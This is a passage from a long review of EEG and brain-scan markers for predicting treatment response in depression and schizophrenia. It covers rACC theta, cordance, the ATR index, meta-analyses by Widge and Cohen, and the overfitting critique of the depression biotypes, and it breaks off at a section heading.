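EMBARC's two main EEG markers, rACC theta and the SELSER signature, came late in a long search. EEG is safe, cheaper than a brain scan and possible in an ordinary clinic, so researchers have used it to try to predict response to many antidepressants and to brain stimulation. Most published markers predict response better than chance. But researchers have rarely retested a marker on new patients using the same method, and results from the largest trial, iSPOT-D, contradicted most of the earlier work on rACC theta.

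### How an EEG marker is made

Most EEG markers, like those of Jaworska and colleagues, are based on the power in each frequency band of a resting recording. Rajpurkar, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of a Machine Learning Model Based on Pretreatment Symptoms*, used 26 electrodes and five bands, and measured both absolute power (the amount in a band) and relative power (the band's share of the total). That makes 260 numbers per recording, and comparisons between bands or hemispheres add more. A band's relative power can change even when its absolute power doesn't. For example, if a patient's alpha power rises and theta stays the same, relative theta falls.

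Markers such as rACC theta also depend on source estimation, which infers where in the brain the scalp signal came from. Infinitely many patterns of brain activity could produce the same scalp recording, so each algorithm adds assumptions to reach a single answer, and two algorithms can give different answers for the same patient.

Finally, the researcher chooses a threshold, often by trying every possible value and keeping the one that best separates responders from non-responders. Accuracy measured in those same patients will then be higher than it would be in new patients.

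Laboratories record and analyse EEG differently. *Resting and TMS-EEG markers of treatment response in major depressive disorder* (Strafella, Chen and colleagues, 2022) lists studies that used from 4 to 128 electrodes and recorded for between 30 seconds and 20 minutes. Most began the theta band at 4 Hz, but one began it at 2 Hz. Two papers on "frontal theta" may therefore have measured rather different things.

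### Alpha power and asymmetry

Researchers generally interpret higher alpha power as a sign of less activity in the brain region below the electrode. Alpha asymmetry is the difference in alpha power between matching points on the right and left of the head.

Early results were encouraging. *Mechanisms of antidepressant resistance* describes a study in which patients who responded to amitriptyline had more alpha activity at the back of the head, and another in which imipramine responders had more alpha and less theta than non-responders. In a third, patients who did not respond to fluoxetine had less alpha on the left than on the right, while responders tended to show the reverse. A later study reviewed by Schiller did not replicate this asymmetry. In that study, 93.3% of patients with more alpha than the median healthy person responded, but half of all responders had less alpha than that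 median.

These studies were small, and many did not assign the drugs at random. iSPOT-D, the International Study to Predict Optimized Treatment in Depression, was much larger. Between 2008 and 2013 it enrolled 1,008 adults with depression who had never taken an antidepressant or had stopped long enough ago for the drug to clear. The investigators randomly assigned them to eight weeks of escitalopram, sertraline or extended-release venlafaxine. The first two are selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors (SSRIs), and venlafaxine also acts on noradrenaline. Patients and doctors knew which drug each patient was taking. The investigators left out a placebo group to imitate the ordinary choice between active drugs. The trial can therefore show whether a marker predicts a better response to one of the three drugs than to the others, but not whether it predicts a better response to a drug than to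 placebo.

Alpha power at the front or back of the head did not predict outcome in iSPOT-D, nor did it distinguish patients from healthy volunteers. Women with relatively more alpha on the right side of the forehead did respond better to escitalopram and sertraline, but not to venlafaxine. If this effect is real, it is a moderator, and it could help a woman and her doctor choose between an SSRI and venlafaxine. But the researchers found it in only one sex and with one kind of drug, after the overall result was negative, and searching through subgroups often produces such patterns by chance. It needs a new trial designed to test it.

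The wider evidence on asymmetry is no stronger. The 2025 review *Application of Treatment Response Biomarkers from Major Depression to Perinatal Depression* cites a meta-analysis in which frontal alpha asymmetry did not consistently predict treatment response or even distinguish depressed people from healthy ones.

### Theta and the reversal in iSPOT-D

Studies before iSPOT-D had linked high theta in the rACC to a good response, but high theta across the frontal cortex to a poor one. *Frontal and rostral anterior cingulate (rACC) theta EEG in depression* (2015) tested whether these seemingly contradictory findings could both be true by estimating the theta from each region separately in iSPOT-D recordings.

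The analysis included 655 patients, according to Strafella and colleagues. Patients with high theta activity in the frontal cortex or the rostral anterior cingulate cortex (rACC) were less likely to respond. The effect was small, and it was strongest in patients whose earlier treatments had failed. High theta was not associated with a failure to remit. In contrast, 19 of 23 earlier studies had linked higher rACC activity to a better outcome, and EMBARC later did so too.

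According to Schiller, the iSPOT-D researchers suggested three reasons for the conflict: different drugs, different degrees of treatment resistance and different electrode layouts.

Differences in medication are unlikely to explain the conflicting results. A third of iSPOT-D's patients took sertraline, the drug used in EMBARC. Strafella and colleagues list a study of fluoxetine and venlafaxine in which higher rACC theta was associated with response, so studies with opposite results have also used venlafaxine.

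Treatment resistance fits the data better. EMBARC excluded patients who had already taken an antidepressant without success in their current episode, while iSPOT-D found its strongest effect in patients with previous failures. High theta might predict a good response in patients new to treatment and a poor one after several failures. This would explain the reversal only if high theta predicted a good response among iSPOT-D patients without earlier failures. A weaker link to poor response in that group would not be enough. Even if the explanation is right, a clinic could not interpret a theta reading without the patient's treatment history, which predicts outcome to some degree on its own.

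The electrode layout could matter because source estimation is less precise with fewer electrodes. iSPOT-D used 26 and EMBARC used 72. If the algorithm could not separate the rACC from the surrounding frontal cortex, both estimates would mostly reflect frontal theta and both would predict a poor response, as they did in iSPOT-D. But at least two of the smaller studies that found the usual link used only 36 electrodes, so a low number does not by itself produce the reversal.

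The timing of the recording may also matter. *Rostral Anterior Cingulate Activity in Major Depressive Disorder* reports EEG recordings of 22 patients taken five weeks before sertraline treatment and again immediately before it. The second recording predicted response significantly better. If rACC theta shifts over a few weeks, a single recording is a poor measure of any lasting trait, and studies that record at different times will produce conflicting results.

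Another possibility is that the true relationship is weak and that small studies with the expected result were easier to publish. None of the evidence excludes this. The company Brain Resource funded the iSPOT-D theta study, although *Frontal and rostral anterior cingulate (rACC) theta EEG in depression* states that the funder placed no constraints on the analysis or writing.

### Cordance

Cordance is an attempt to get more from theta by combining absolute and relative power. *Predicting treatment response using EEG in major depressive disorder* describes the calculation. The researcher divides the absolute power at an electrode by the highest absolute power found at any electrode in that band, does the same for relative power, subtracts one half from each, and adds the results:

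cordance = (A / Amax − 0.5) + (R / Rmax − 0.5)

Each electrode's score is calculated by expressing its absolute power and its relative power as fractions of their maximums, subtracting 0.5 from each, and adding the results. An electrode at 80% of the maximum absolute power and 90% of the maximum relative power scores 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7. One at 20% and 70% scores −0.3 + 0.2 = −0.1. The developers believed that this score tracks blood flow in the cortex below the electrode better than either kind of power alone.

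The usual marker is a fall in theta cordance at the front of the head during the first week of treatment. In a placebo-controlled study of fluoxetine and venlafaxine, this fall predicted response at eight weeks with 72% accuracy, and patients who improved on placebo did not show it. This suggests that cordance reflects an effect of the drug, whereas rACC theta does not appear to.

But other results complicate that reading. Two of the analyses listed by Strafella and colleagues found that a fall during an introductory week on placebo, before patients took any active drug, was also related to later response, though in one of them only for women. Several of the positive analyses probably share patients as well, since three of them include groups of exactly 13 people on fluoxetine and 24 on venlafaxine.

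A Czech group (Bares and colleagues) reported that cordance fell in patients who responded to venlafaxine and in those who responded to magnetic brain stimulation (TMS), with 25 patients in each study. In another TMS study, with 42 patients, cordance did not predict response. Even if the positive results hold up, a doctor can use a fall in cordance to decide whether to continue a treatment, but not which one to start, because the fall accompanies improvement on two very different treatments.

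### The Antidepressant Treatment Response index

The Antidepressant Treatment Response (ATR) index is a proprietary score from 0 to 100. It combines relative theta and alpha power with absolute power in two overlapping alpha bands, one measured at the start and the other after a week on the drug. *Resting and TMS-EEG markers of treatment response in major depressive disorder* notes that nobody is sure how the score relates to brain activity.

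In an initial study, 82 patients took an SSRI or venlafaxine. A retrospective analysis found that the index predicted response with 70% accuracy, 82% sensitivity and 54% specificity. Predicting that every patient would respond would have been correct for the 54.9% who did.

The main test was BRITE-MD (Biomarkers for Rapid Identification of Treatment Effectiveness in Major Depression). All patients took escitalopram for a week. The researchers then randomly assigned them to stay on it, switch to bupropion or take both drugs. Among the 73 patients who took escitalopram throughout, the index predicted response with 74% accuracy, 58% sensitivity and 91% specificity. It picked out about 25 patients as likely responders, of whom 22 responded, and missed another 16 responders. The researchers had chosen the threshold using these same 73 patients.

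The larger analysis covered 220 patients from all three arms and comes closer than most EEG research to the choice a doctor faces. Of the patients with low scores, 28% responded if they stayed on escitalopram and 53% if they switched to bupropion (p = 0.034). Of the patients with high scores who stayed on escitalopram, 68% responded. The index did not help predict response to the two drugs combined.

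A low score after one week could therefore be a reason to switch. But the index is a moderator only if patients with high scores gain less from switching than patients with low scores. The p-value is also modest, and the analysis comes from the same trial as the first, so it is not a replication.

Later work has been less favourable. *Predicting treatment response using EEG in major depressive disorder* includes a trial of 180 patients on escitalopram or bupropion in which the index predicted remission with 64.4% accuracy and an AUC of 0.635. Widge, Bilge and colleagues (2019), in *Electroencephalographic Biomarkers for Treatment Response Prediction in Major Depressive Illness*, point out that the BRITE-MD papers used version 4.1 of the formula, but the trial's protocol and earlier posters had named version 4.0. One of the papers mentioned cross-validation but gave no cross-validated accuracy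 in its main text or abstract. Widge had tested the same version on patients receiving TMS, and it did not predict their response. Widge and colleagues conclude that the index has worked across drugs only when its developers tested it.

### Does EEG add anything to a symptom questionnaire?

Rajpurkar and colleagues used the iSPOT-D data to train a machine-learning model to predict improvement on each of the 21 symptoms in a long version of the HAM-D. The model used EEG features and the patient's starting scores. Of the 1,008 patients, 286 had dropped out, 125 had no EEG and 79 had incomplete measurements, leaving 518. The researchers measured success with the C index, which is the chance that the model correctly picks which of two patients improved more.

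The model reached 0.8 or higher on 12 symptoms. Most of this performance came from the patients' starting scores. For every symptom, the best predictor of improvement was its initial severity, partly because a patient who starts without a symptom cannot improve on it. The model did best on rare symptoms such as loss of insight (0.963) and worst on depressed mood (0.662), which matters more to most patients.

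Adding EEG to the starting scores gave a statistically significant gain for 4 of the 21 symptoms. The largest gain was 0.035, for loss of energy. For depressed mood, the gain was 0.016, with a confidence interval that included zero. Adding the drug each patient had taken did not significantly improve the model for any symptom, so any contribution from the EEG was probably prognostic. Rajpurkar and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the model only within the trial used to develop it.

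EEG contributed somewhat more in a study of 109 patients receiving TMS. Patients' starting scores on a depression questionnaire predicted response with 75.1% accuracy, and an EEG measure of alpha activity did so with 69.3%. Combining the two raised accuracy to 79.2%, about four percentage points above the questionnaire alone.

In a smaller drug trial, with 47 patients, predictions based on the change in cordance were 74% to 81% accurate and those based on clinical information were 66% accurate, but a model combining the two was only 64% to 66% accurate. When extra information makes predictions worse, the sample is usually too small to estimate how much weight to give each measurement.

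### The 2019 meta-analysis

Widge and colleagues reviewed the EEG research on behalf of the American Psychiatric Association. They expected to find that EEG could not reliably predict response, and deliberately chose methods that favoured the opposite result. They accepted any EEG measure, any treatment and any definition of response. When a study had analysed the same marker in several ways, they used the analysis with the highest positive predictive value. They also ignored the direction of an effect, so studies finding that cordance falls in responders and studies finding that it rises both counted as evidence that cordance predicts response.

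Their review covers 76 articles and 81 markers, of which they could pool 57. The pooled sensitivity was 0.72, the specificity 0.68 and the AUC 0.76, so the average marker is about as accurate as the example test in the first section (0.70 for both sensitivity and specificity). No type of marker did significantly better than another, and accuracy had not improved over the years.

Widge and colleagues think even this modest accuracy is an overestimate. The median study had 25 patients. Of the 36 studies that tested several EEG features, 24 reported no correction for multiple testing. Studies reported significant results for 71 markers, but researchers had checked only 6 of these by cross-validation or on separate patients, and 3 of those 6 came from the same first author. None of the studies was a planned replication in new patients with the same drugs and outcome measures.

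The analysis also found strong signs of publication bias. If researchers publish everything, the results of small studies should scatter widely around the true effect, and some should show little or no effect. Here, small studies with weak results were largely missing, and a test for this imbalance gave a p-value of about 5 in 100 million.

The pooled diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a positive result in responders divided by the odds in non-responders, was about 6.6, but the three most precise estimates were all lower. The highest of the three was about 4.4. The other two came from an iSPOT-D marker of alertness, which had a ratio of 1.8 for escitalopram and 1.0 for venlafaxine, meaning that it did not distinguish responders to venlafaxine from non-responders. Two small studies, by contrast, had ratios above 150.

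Widge and colleagues concluded that psychiatrists should not use EEG to choose treatments, and that companies were selling EEG tests for this purpose without adequate evidence. Two of the researchers had patents pending on using electrical brain markers to select patients for brain stimulation, so the criticism did not come from outsiders rejecting the whole approach.

### Did later studies fix the faults?

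Most of the older studies had not tested their predictions on data held out from training, but two later meta-analyses required this. *Predicting treatment response using EEG in major depressive disorder* (2022) included only machine-learning studies that had used cross-validation or separate training and test sets. *Electroencephalography for predicting antidepressant treatment success* (Cohen, Zantvoord and colleagues, 2023) required cross-validation. Both found higher accuracy than Widge and colleagues had.

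| | Widge and colleagues (2019) | *Predicting treatment response using EEG* (2022) | Cohen and colleagues (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence pooled | 57 markers | 12 studies, 758 patients | 15 studies, 479 patients |
| Sensitivity | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Specificity | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| AUC | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Testing on unseen patients | 6 of 71 significant markers | All internally validated, but 9 of 15 reviewed studies had no holdout set | All cross-validated, none externally validated |

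Taken at face value, the results in the last column would make EEG a test that many clinics would want. Cohen and colleagues say that EEG can predict response with high accuracy, but that a clinical tool would need more rigorous validation. Many of the studies had serious flaws, such as using data from all the patients to choose features before cross-validating. The studies without such flaws did about as well, which is some evidence for the results.

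The samples were still small. The 15 studies in the 2023 analysis drew on only 12 groups of patients, averaging 40 people each. In the 2022 analysis, the largest study, a 180-patient test of the ATR index, had the lowest accuracy, while every study with fewer than 60 patients reported accuracy close to 80% or higher. One group did report nearly 90% with 147 patients, but the average accuracy depends heavily on small studies of the kind Widge and colleagues had warned about.

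Specific EEG features have also been hard to reproduce. One team found more theta power at the front of the head in patients who responded to TMS (p = 0.006), then found no such difference when it repeated the design. The studies in the 2022 review used such different electrodes and features that no consistent set of markers emerged. The review's accuracy figure combines results from different models, so it may not match the accuracy of the one model a clinic would have to choose.

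Cross-validation has become more common since 2019, but these reviews found little of the external validation and direct replication that Widge and colleagues had asked for. Waller and colleagues did not provide these in 2026 either, because they developed their model on EMBARC's recordings.

### Are the signals real?

Widge and colleagues doubted the strength and reliability of the link between resting brain activity and scores on a symptom checklist, but they said their results do not make the EEG findings unreal. Alpha and theta rhythms have well-established ties to attention and mental control. Experiments in animals and humans connect the loudness dependence of auditory responses to serotonin. Cordance and the ATR index both changed in patients who improved on medication, but neither changed much in those who improved on placebo.

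Pooling 57 markers and many treatments into one average would also hide an EEG measure that predicted response to one drug in one biological subtype of depression. Widge and colleagues accept this limitation and add that patients who don't respond to one class of drug often respond to another, so there is no obvious reason to expect a single measure to predict response to all of them. A prognostic marker could still predict improvement across treatments.

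These arguments justify more research, but they do not show that the existing tests are good enough to use. A signal can reflect serotonin or blood flow and still predict too poorly how one patient will do over the next eight weeks. The *Canadian Network for Mood and Anxiety Treatments (CANMAT) 2023 Update* accepts that the loudness measure has a reproducible link to SSRI response but does not recommend routine use of EEG to choose a first treatment. Widge and colleagues suggest recording patients during standard tasks, which would engage the circuit of interest more strongly and give stable readings across sessions. They also propose studying groups of patients who share a measurable problem in behaviour or brain function, because a diagnosis of depression probably covers several conditions.

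## Can brain scans predict who will respond?

MRI and PET scanners can measure the brain's anatomy and chemistry as well as its activity. Researchers have searched these scans for markers, with results broadly similar to those from EEG. Published accuracy is close to 80%, but most samples are small, and few teams have tested a finished marker on new patients. The best-known attempt to split depression into biological subtypes also used brain scans.

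### What the scans measure

Structural MRI measures the size and shape of brain regions, such as the volume of the hippocampus or the thickness of the cortex. A related method, diffusion tensor imaging, maps the fibres that connect regions. In task fMRI, researchers track blood oxygenation while patients do a task in the scanner, such as EMBARC's emotional-conflict test.

In resting fMRI, the patient lies still without doing a task, often for only five or six minutes, and researchers calculate functional connectivity as the correlation between the signals from two brain regions. Head movement can distort these correlations. Rubio, a psychiatrist who works on scan-based markers for schizophrenia, warns that if restless patients also tend to have different outcomes, a marker that seems to predict response may actually be measuring how much patients move.

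Positron emission tomography (PET) maps where a radioactive tracer collects. One common tracer is a labelled form of glucose, which shows how much glucose each brain region is using. Other tracers show how fast the brain makes dopamine. Rubio thinks PET is too expensive and scarce for routine psychiatric use, whereas many hospitals already have MRI.

### The insula and the choice between therapy and a drug

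One PET finding comes unusually close to what a psychiatrist needs. *Application of positron emission tomography in psychiatry* summarises a study in which McGrath and colleagues measured brain glucose use in patients with depression, then randomly assigned them to the antidepressant escitalopram or to cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a structured talking treatment. Patients with low activity in the insula, a fold of cortex deep in the side of the brain, tended to remit with CBT and do poorly on escitalopram. The opposite was true of patients with high activity.

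If this is right, the better treatment depends on the scan, so the marker could change which treatment a doctor chooses. The study did not need a placebo group to show this, because the choice is between two active treatments, which the researchers assigned at random.

Other PET studies offer less support. *Neuroscience-based psychotherapy* cites two in which CBT responders had low activity in the subgenual cingulate, a region near the front of the brain, but only McGrath's reported the insula result. *Neuroimaging Biomarkers for Predicting Treatment Response and Recurrence of Major Depressive Disorder* describes another study in which glucose use in the thalamus, midbrain and putamen predicted remission.

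PReDICT compared the same two treatments and added a third, the antidepressant duloxetine. The trial's protocol, *Predictors of remission in depression to individual and combined treatments (PReDICT)*, called for 400 patients who had never been treated for depression. Each would receive one treatment for 12 weeks, and those who remitted would be followed for another 21 months. The candidate predictors included genes, hormones, immune measures, personality and fMRI scans. Emory University ran the trial from 2007 to 2013 and enrolled 344 people, according to *Indoxyl sulfate, a gut microbiome-derived uremic toxin, is associated with psychic anxiety*.

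Researchers could use PReDICT to look for fMRI markers that separate people who need therapy from people who need a drug. But fMRI does not measure glucose use, so these scans could not directly retest the insula marker. The trial also assigned treatment at random, regardless of patients' scans. A trial of the marker itself would have to compare patients treated according to their scans with patients treated as usual.

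### Four biotypes of depression

*Resting-state connectivity biomarkers define neurophysiological subtypes of depression* (Drysdale, Grosenick and colleagues, 2016) started from the idea that depression is several illnesses with one name. The researchers pooled resting fMRI scans from 1,188 people, 458 of whom had depression. They looked for subtypes in 220 patients from two sites, all of whom had tried at least two antidepressants without improving.

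They first calculated the connectivity between every pair of 258 brain regions, about 33,000 numbers per patient, and adjusted these for age and site. They then kept the 178 connections that correlated most clearly with at least one of the 17 symptoms on the HAM-D. This count comes from *Evaluating the evidence for biotypes of depression* by Dinga, Schmaal and colleagues (2019), who later tried the procedure on other patients.

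The next step was canonical correlation analysis, which looks for relationships between two sets of measurements. Let x be a patient's list of connection strengths and y the same patient's list of symptom scores. The method chooses two sets of weights, a and b, that make this correlation across patients as large as possible:

correlation(a·x, b·y)

Here a·x is a weighted sum of the connections (a "brain score"), and b·y is a weighted sum of the symptoms. The method then finds a second pair of scores uncorrelated with the first. In the 220 patients, the first brain score correlated with loss of pleasure (anhedonia) and slowed movement, and the second with anxiety and insomnia. Both correlations were above 0.9.

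The two brain scores give each patient a point on a two-dimensional plot. Drysdale and colleagues grouped these points by hierarchical clustering, which starts with each patient as a separate group and repeatedly merges the closest groups. They chose four groups, partly because this number gave the highest ratio of differences between groups to differences within them.

They then looked at 124 patients who had received five weeks of magnetic stimulation (TMS) over the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, near the midline at the front of the brain.

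| Biotype | Prominent symptoms | Improved after TMS |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anxiety, fatigue | 33 of 40 (82.5%) |
| 2 | Fatigue | 4 of 16 (25.0%) |
| 3 | Anhedonia, slowed movement | 25 of 41 (61.0%) |
| 4 | Anxiety, anhedonia, slowed movement | 8 of 27 (29.6%) |

"Improved" here means that a patient's HAM-D score fell by more than 25%. The usual standard for response is 50%, and the biotypes also differed by that standard. A classifier that used connectivity and biotype together predicted who would improve with 89.6% accuracy in cross-validation, compared with 78.3% for connectivity alone and 62.6% for symptoms alone. The symptom model was a weak baseline because it used only insomnia, anhedonia and slowed movement. In 30 further patients, the combined classifier was about 90% accurate, but with so few people the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 95%.

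All 124 patients received real stimulation, so there was no sham group for comparison. The biotypes could therefore be prognostic, meaning that patients with biotype 1 may have been more likely to recover with or without real stimulation.

### Where overfitting could enter

The first problem is how the connections were chosen. Testing 33,000 connections against 17 symptoms produces about 560,000 correlations. Even if no connection were truly related to any symptom, about 2,800 correlations would pass the threshold that Drysdale and colleagues used (p < 0.005). The chosen connections will therefore seem related to symptoms in these patients, whether or not they are related in anyone else.

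Canonical correlation then adjusts 178 connection weights using data from only 220 patients. An ordinary regression on 178 predictors made of random numbers would be expected to explain 178/219, or 81%, of the variation in any outcome, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.9. Canonical correlation can fit more closely than that because it also adjusts the weights on the symptoms, so a correlation above 0.9 is roughly what pure noise would produce.

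Dinga and colleagues applied nearly the same procedure to brain scans of 187 people in the Netherlands with depression, anxiety or both, and found correlations of 0.99 and 0.97 between brain connectivity and symptoms. The conventional significance test, which doesn't account for the earlier selection of connections, gave p < 0.0001. They then shuffled the symptom scores so that each brain was paired with another person's symptoms, and repeated both the selection and the correlation. In 64% of the shuffles, the first correlation was at least as high as in the real data. In cross-validation, the two correlations fell to 0.07 and −0.07.

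Clustering has a similar weakness, because the algorithm returns groups even when the data contain none. Three clusters seemed to fit the Dutch data best, but Dinga and colleagues often found equally distinct clusters in simulated patients drawn from a single bell-shaped distribution with no subtypes (p = 0.45 on one index and 0.19 on another). Drysdale and colleagues had not run this test. They had checked that their clusters were stable, but only after selecting the connections and calculating the weights. In the Dutch data, removing one person before those steps could change the weights greatly.

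This is strong evidence against the procedure but weaker evidence against the biotypes, because the Dutch patients differed from the original ones. They were less ill, 30% were not depressed when scanned, and a quarter had only an anxiety disorder. They also rated their own symptoms on a different questionnaire. Dinga and colleagues say their study is not a direct replication and that differences like these make a negative result hard to interpret. But FORRT's *FLoRA Replication Atlas*, a database of replication studies, lists one replication of the biotype paper and classes it as failed.

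Drysdale and colleagues also sorted patients outside the clustering sample by connectivity alone, and each group had symptoms like those of the original biotype. Dinga and colleagues accept that this would not happen if connectivity and symptoms were unrelated. They did not test the reported prediction of TMS response. Overfitting in the first steps does not easily explain that prediction, because Drysdale and colleagues formed the biotypes without using treatment outcomes, and there is no particular reason to expect noise in the brain scores to line up with improvement weeks later. The prediction still needs a test in a large new sample.

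Even if the brain scores are real, the four categories may not help. Dinga and colleagues point out that a slight move across the border between biotypes 1 and 2 would cut a patient's predicted chance of improvement from about 80% to 20%. A forecast based directly on the two scores would change gradually and use more of the information they contain.

### The reply and later subtypes

Drysdale and colleagues called their four biotypes an initial solution and asked for a replication in an equally large sample from one site. Several of the same researchers later studied a large single-site sample in *Dimensional and Categorical Solutions to Parsing Depression Heterogeneity* (Dunlop, Grosenick and colleagues, 2024). They acknowledged that scanner artefacts and overfitting had been problems in earlier work, and used a regularised version of canonical correlation, which penalises large weights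 to make overfitting less likely. They found three links between connectivity and symptoms that held up in data left out of the fitting. Clustering again gave four subtypes, and this time they passed a permutation test (p < 0.05).

This answers much of the statistical criticism, but the treatment finding does not fully match the earlier one. Dunlop and colleagues found that the subtypes with less anhedonia responded best to TMS. In the 2016 data, biotype 3 had prominent anhedonia but the second-best response, while biotype 2 lacked prominent anhedonia and had the worst response. The treatment could explain some of the difference, since the later study included stimulation of a second site, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex.

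Other teams have found different subtypes. HMP Global Learning Network reported on a study led by Mingrui Xia that found two, using scans from 1,148 patients. Leanne Williams and colleagues began with six brain circuits that earlier research had tied to depression and anxiety. According to Psychiatry at the Margins' *Biotypes in Depression and Anxiety*, patients in their different subtypes responded differently to medication and to behavioural therapy. Starting from a few known circuits avoids a search through tens of thousands of connections, but it will miss subtypes that involve other parts of the brain.

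Another proposal is a "cognitive biotype", in which two brain regions involved in self-control communicate poorly. *A cognitive neural circuit biotype of depression showing functional and behavioral improvement* followed 43 veterans through TMS. Connectivity and performance on tests of self-control improved only in those who started with low connectivity. However, people chosen for a low first reading tend to score closer to average the second time, even without treatment. The finding also concerns cognition, which can improve while depression does not.

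Conor Liston, the senior researcher on the 2016 biotype paper, writes in *Restoring Dysfunctional Brain Circuits in Depression* (2026) that much of his group's work is instead about what controls the changes in mood over time that define depression. Comparing patients' scans from a single moment reveals little about those changes.

### The subgenual cingulate and where to stimulate

TMS usually targets the left dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which is large enough that clinicians have to choose a spot within it. Fox and colleagues asked whether connectivity with the subgenual cingulate could explain why some spots work better. *Revisiting Hemispheric Asymmetry in Mood Regulation* reports their finding that stimulation worked better at spots whose activity tended to fall when subgenual activity rose. The strength of this inverse relationship explained 70% of the variation in outcome.

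That is a correlation of about 0.84, far higher than the 0.60 of EMBARC's SELSER signature, and surprising given how noisy symptom scales are. Unlike most markers, this one depends on where the clinician places the coil, so a patient whose current target has the wrong connectivity may still be a good candidate for TMS at a different target.

*Revisiting Hemispheric Asymmetry in Mood Regulation* says that later studies replicated the approach and raised response rates to between 44% and 90%, well above those in early TMS trials. But response rates also depend on patients, doses and expectations, which differ between trials, and the wide range suggests that these differences matter. A fair test would randomly assign patients to connectivity-guided or standard targeting, and the British trial BRIGhTMIND later randomised patients to a form of connectivity-guided TMS. In 2021, *Resting State Functional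 Connectivity Biomarkers of Treatment Response in Mood Disorders*, by Taylor, Kurt and Anand, reported that psychiatry still had no validated treatment biomarkers.

### How accurate is MRI on average?

The group behind the 2023 EEG meta-analysis had already published one on MRI, *Magnetic resonance imaging for individual prediction of treatment response* (Cohen, Zantvoord and colleagues, 2021). It pooled 22 samples with 957 patients and excluded studies that had tested a model only on the patients used to build it. The overall AUC was 0.84. The treatments included electroconvulsive therapy (ECT), in which doctors induce a seizure under anaesthetic.

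| Treatment | Sensitivity (95% interval) | Specificity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Medication | 75% (68–82) | 72% (64–80) |
| ECT | 80% (73–85) | 83% (72–90) |
| Psychotherapy | 84% (68–92) | 72% (39–92) |
| TMS | 79% (71–86) | 82% (74–88) |
| All treatments | 77% (71–82) | 79% (73–84) |

None of the differences between treatments was statistically significant, and structural scans predicted response about as well as functional ones. The TMS row depends heavily on the biotype study, which contributed 154 of the 187 patients in the row's three samples.

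In 2012, a working group of the American Psychiatric Association proposed 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity as the minimum for clinical use. The ECT studies meet this standard, but the medication studies do not. Even a test that meets it might not settle whether to try ECT. Around half of patients with treatment-resistant depression remit with ECT, so if the pooled figures hold, a patient whose scan predicts no remission would still have about a 19% chance of it. That may be reason enough to try ECT for someone who is severely ill and has not been helped by several other treatments.

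Accuracy was lower in larger samples (p = 0.044). The median sample was only 33 people, and 85% of the studies used leave-one-out cross-validation, which trains a model on all patients but one and then tests it on that one. Few studies tested their model on a separate group. Ten studies lost at least 30% of their patients and 11 did not explain their dropouts, which matters because patients who drop out may be less likely to have responded.

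Cohen and colleagues could not tell whether reported accuracy fell with sample size because of publication bias or because large studies include a greater variety of patients. They found conference abstracts reporting accuracies of 73% to 95%, similar to the published ones, and took this as a sign against publication bias. This is weak evidence, because researchers also choose which results to present at conferences. If variety is the cause, the lower figures from large studies better estimate how accurate the predictions would be in an ordinary clinic.

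Cohen and colleagues suggest that each hospital could get around the problem by training a model on its own scanner and patients. Local models would probably be more accurate, but every hospital would need enough treated patients to build one and more to check it. As of 2021, no MRI study had used a prediction to decide which of two treatments a patient received.

### The striatal connectivity index in schizophrenia

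Researchers looking for a marker in schizophrenia had a stronger biological lead. Antipsychotic drugs act on dopamine receptors, which are dense in the striatum, a structure deep in the brain. PET studies reviewed in *The pharmacological treatment of schizophrenia* consistently link high dopamine production there to more severe psychosis.

The striatal connectivity index makes this measurable with an ordinary MRI scanner. It combines the strengths of 91 connections between the striatum and other brain regions into one score. Its developers built it from scans of people in their first episode of psychosis, then tested it on 40 newly hospitalised patients with long-standing illness. *Molecular Underpinning of Treatment-Resistant Schizophrenia* gives a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 75%, and Rubio gives an overall accuracy of 78%.

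This was a harder test than most depression markers have faced, because the second group was at a different stage of illness. But with 40 patients, the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 62% to 88%. In *Dorsal striatial hypoconnectivity predicts antipsychotic medication treatment response in first‐episode psychosis*, Nelson, Kraguljac and colleagues (2022) also linked striatal connectivity to treatment response, but they analysed two parts of the striatum separately and did not retest the index.

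*Psychotic relapse prediction via biomarker monitoring*, a later study by Rubio's team, compared the index among 50 patients who had relapsed. Scores were lower in the 23 who relapsed while taking their medication than in the 27 who had stopped. This fits the idea that a low score marks people whom the drugs do not protect. But the team scanned the patients after they relapsed, so the relapse might have caused the low scores.

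The index would be most useful for deciding when to stop trying standard drugs. Clozapine can help patients when other antipsychotics fail, but it has serious side effects, so doctors usually try other drugs first. *Candidate biomarkers in psychiatric disorders* (Abi-Dargham, Moeller and colleagues, 2023) gives prescribing clozapine as an example of a high-stakes decision where a marker would be worth having, and names the striatal index among a few candidates that deserve definitive testing. Rubio, a co-author of the review, says researchers still need to find out whether the index works on other scanners and in other populations, and whether a patient scanned twice gets the same score.

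## What happened when a marker chose the patients or the treatment?

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from researchers who treated patients and then related the outcomes to a marker. A clinic would have to measure the marker before treatment and act on the result. A few trials have done this, either by using a marker to decide which patients to study or by giving doctors the marker result before they chose a treatment.

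### What each design can prove

In an enrichment trial, researchers enrol only marker-positive patients and randomise them to drug or placebo. M in the first section's equation is then 1 for everyone, which leaves:

Y = (b0 + b2) + (b1 + b3)·T

An enrichment trial estimates b1 + b3, the drug's whole benefit for marker-positive patients. A clear result could justify giving them the drug, but it can't show that the marker mattered. The trial would find the same three-point benefit whether the drug adds three points for everybody (b1 = 3, b3 = 0) or only for marker-positive patients (b1 = 0, b3 = 3). Testing patients for the marker is worthwhile only in the second case. To tell the two cases apart, researchers must also randomise marker-negative patients to drug or placebo, which makes the trial a stratified one.

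In a strategy trial, researchers randomise patients to marker-guided or ordinary care. The trial shows whether patients do better when their doctors have the test, which is what matters most to a health service, but it doesn't show why. For example, doctors who receive a test report might prescribe more drug combinations, and those might help even if the report didn't match the right drug to the right patient.

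Strategy trials also need a lot of patients, because many of them would get the same treatment with or without the test. Suppose a marker changes the prescription for 40% of patients and raises their chance of responding from 50% to 70%. The response rate across the guided group then rises only from 50% to 58%, and detecting that difference with 80% power takes about 600 patients per group. Testing everyone but randomising only those whose prescription would change would take about 90 per group. Trials of genetically guided prescribing have the same problem.

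### ALTO-100 and the memory test

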